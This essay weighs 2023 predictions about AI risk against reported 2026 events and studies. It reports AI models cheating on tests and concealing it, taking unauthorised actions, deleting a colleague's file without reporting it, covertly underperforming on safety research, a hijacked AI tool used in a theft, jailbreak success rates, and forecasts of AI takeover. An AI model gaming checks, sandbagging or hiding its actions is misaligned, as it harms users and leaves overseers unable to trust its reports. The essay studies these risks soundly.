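In 2023 Kapoor and Narayanan expected attackers to take over AI assistants that companies had connected to their own systems. In late October 2026 hackers stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, and the FBI blamed North Korea, as The Record reported. Binance's investigation, which Futurism summarised, described months of preparation that included sham job interviews and the hijacking of one of Binance's own AI tools. In The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* (2026), the security executive Ori Segal argued that the hijacked tool was the only new element, and that the thieves could have carried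 out every other step without AI.

That is very close to what the critics described, though on a larger scale than most of them probably expected. It is harder to say how much of the loss depended on the tool, because thieves this patient might have found another way in. The critics were also right that such attacks don't require a large advance in the models' abilities.

Safeguards have improved, but attackers can still get past them. The security company Gray Swan holds public contests in which people try to break through models' defences. In November's contest, according to its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, the success rate per attempt ranged from 0.3 per cent against the strongest of 24 models to 11.4 per cent against the weakest. Even 0.3 per cent is a concern, because attackers can keep trying. If every attempt had that same chance, an attacker who made about 230 attempts would have about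 a 50 per cent chance of at least one success.

The self-copying worm has so far been more successful in demonstrations than in real attacks. In *Here Comes the AI Worm*, Cohen, Bitton and Nassi (2024) made one that spread between AI email assistants in a test environment.

### Systems that their makers can't reliably control

Before warning of the loss of civilisation, the Future of Life Institute made a more modest complaint in its letter, that "no one – not even their creators – can understand, predict, or reliably control" the AI systems of the day. This part of the letter has held up best. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks. All five cheated, and most did not admit it when the testers asked (Constantin, 2026, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*). In August, Stokel-Walker reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI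 AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests* that agents in a British evaluation had taken unauthorised actions online.

Developers call this kind of cheating reward hacking. A model trained to earn high scores finds a way to earn them without doing the job. Gray Swan measures how often this happens in 25 ordinary work scenarios. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, describes one in which an agent had to free disk space, deleted a large file another team was still using, and finished without reporting the deletion.

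| Model | Developer | Runs in which it cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

The spread suggests that developers can do a lot about the problem, which is better news than the signatories might have expected. But the rate also depends on the circumstances. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents built on six leading models. The agents worked in teams and could see one another's submissions. When their instructions said that any work passing the visible tests would count, a third cheated in the first round, before there was anything to copy. After seeing a teammate's successful cheat, 94 per cent did. Even when an AI reviewer had rejected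 the cheat, 34 per cent of agents still cheated. Instructions that reward passing the tests invite shortcuts, but employers often give instructions like that.

A finding from OpenAI is more troubling, because it involves work meant to make AI safer. *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks*, from November 2026, reports that GPT-6 Astra completed about 10 per cent of the graded items on coding tasks presented as safety research, and about 16 per cent when the same kind of task was labelled as capabilities work. The model did not disclose that it was doing worse, and OpenAI's monitoring mostly missed it. An earlier model had shown almost no gap. The company linked the drop to the model's ethical doubts about some of the tasks, but did not find the exact cause.

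The website Reward Hacking in the Wild has gathered 3,607 complaints about misbehaving AI agents, mainly from places where programmers discuss their work. None describes a loss of control over civilisation. In *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad*, a language model graded the harm as negligible or minor in 79 per cent of the cases and severe in 3.4 per cent, or 121 cases. These are unverified reports from people annoyed enough to post, so they can't show how often agents misbehave. They do show that the person harmed is usually the user, who has lost some files or a day's work.

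A small version of the loss of control that Kapoor and Narayanan called speculative has thus become a harm to users.

### Christiano's coin flip

At the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026, the computer scientist Paul Christiano warned of "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years", the most alarming forecast yet from someone of his standing. He invented the method of training on human ratings that OpenAI used for ChatGPT, and had just joined the OpenAI Foundation's board. According to *Driverless* (Wells, 2026), he meant that AI systems pursuing their own goals would run things, and that a person who wanted to stop them would be as helpless as one who tried to stop the American military. He thought it reasonably likely that many people would die, but his definition of a takeover does not require it.

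Christiano gave several figures that are easy to confuse.

| Event | Period | Chance | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI takeover | Three years | "Something like a coin flip" | Development continues as fast as possible |
| AI takeover | One year | About 10% | None stated |
| AI able to overthrow the government | One year | 1 in 3 | Nobody slows down |

The second figure comes from *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026), and the third from *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), an interview in which he spoke as a private citizen. If both figures assume the same pace, they imply that such a system, once it existed, would have roughly a 30 per cent chance of taking over within that year. His concern rests partly on the evidence about cheating. *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026) explains that he worries that training rewards models for high scores rather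 than for helping people. He also told Patel that no single current method has better than even odds of keeping a superintelligence under control, and that he hopes AI systems will work out the solution themselves. OpenAI's discovery that a model quietly did worse on safety research casts some doubt on that hope.

Narayanan and Kapoor had criticised estimates of this kind in July 2024, in *AI Existential Risk Probabilities Are Too Unreliable to Inform Policy*. An insurer can justify a probability by counting past accidents, and an astronomer can calculate an asteroid's path from a theory. For an AI takeover, there are no past cases to count and no theory from which to calculate the probability. Any estimate therefore rests on personal judgement, and Narayanan and Kapoor argued that expressing that judgement as a number makes it look more exact than it is.

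The critics are right that Christiano's 50 per cent estimate can't be calculated from Gray Swan's table. Two people who accept every result in it could still give probabilities of takeover that differ a hundredfold. But this objection weakens the precision of the warning more than the warning itself. Even if Christiano overstated the three-year risk by a factor of ten, it would still be 5 per cent, far above the level at which Huw Price thinks people must take a danger seriously. Gary Marcus's complaint that nobody has explained how a hostile superintelligence would go on to kill every human also only partly applies, since people could lose control and survive.

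Several years without a catastrophe would be only limited evidence against the forecast. Suppose someone finds Christiano's even odds and a risk of practically zero equally believable. If companies keep racing until November 2029 and nothing happens, that person should still give Christiano's view a one-in-three chance of having been correct. Extinction therefore remains a forecast, as it was in 2023, though there is now better evidence for some of the early steps and still none for the last.

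### A real danger can still distract

The claim that fears about chatbots are fantasy has weakened a good deal, but a realistic fear can still distract from other subjects. COVID-19 was a real threat, and the share of British tweets about the climate fell by more than half when it arrived. A well-founded fear may even take more attention from other subjects, because an editor or a minister can't dismiss it.

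The events of 2026 change what a critic has to prove. Suppose a regulator moves four of its ten inspectors from companion chatbots to runaway agents. In 2023 a critic could have called this a waste because the agents were imaginary. Now the critic has to argue that the four inspectors would have prevented more harm by staying on companion chatbots. That may well be true, since the deaths that families describe in their lawsuits have already happened, while no AI takeover has occurred.

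Sometimes the same people can do both jobs. Gray Swan tested Google's Gemini 4 Hydrogen for cheating, flattering its users and manipulative design tricks, and it scored 18.6, 17.0 and 30.7 per cent respectively. Adding a test to an existing set costs much less than building a second laboratory. But an engineer who finds out why an agent deletes other people's files learns very little about why a teenager can't stop talking to a companion app. That question needs a psychologist, months of observation and its own budget.
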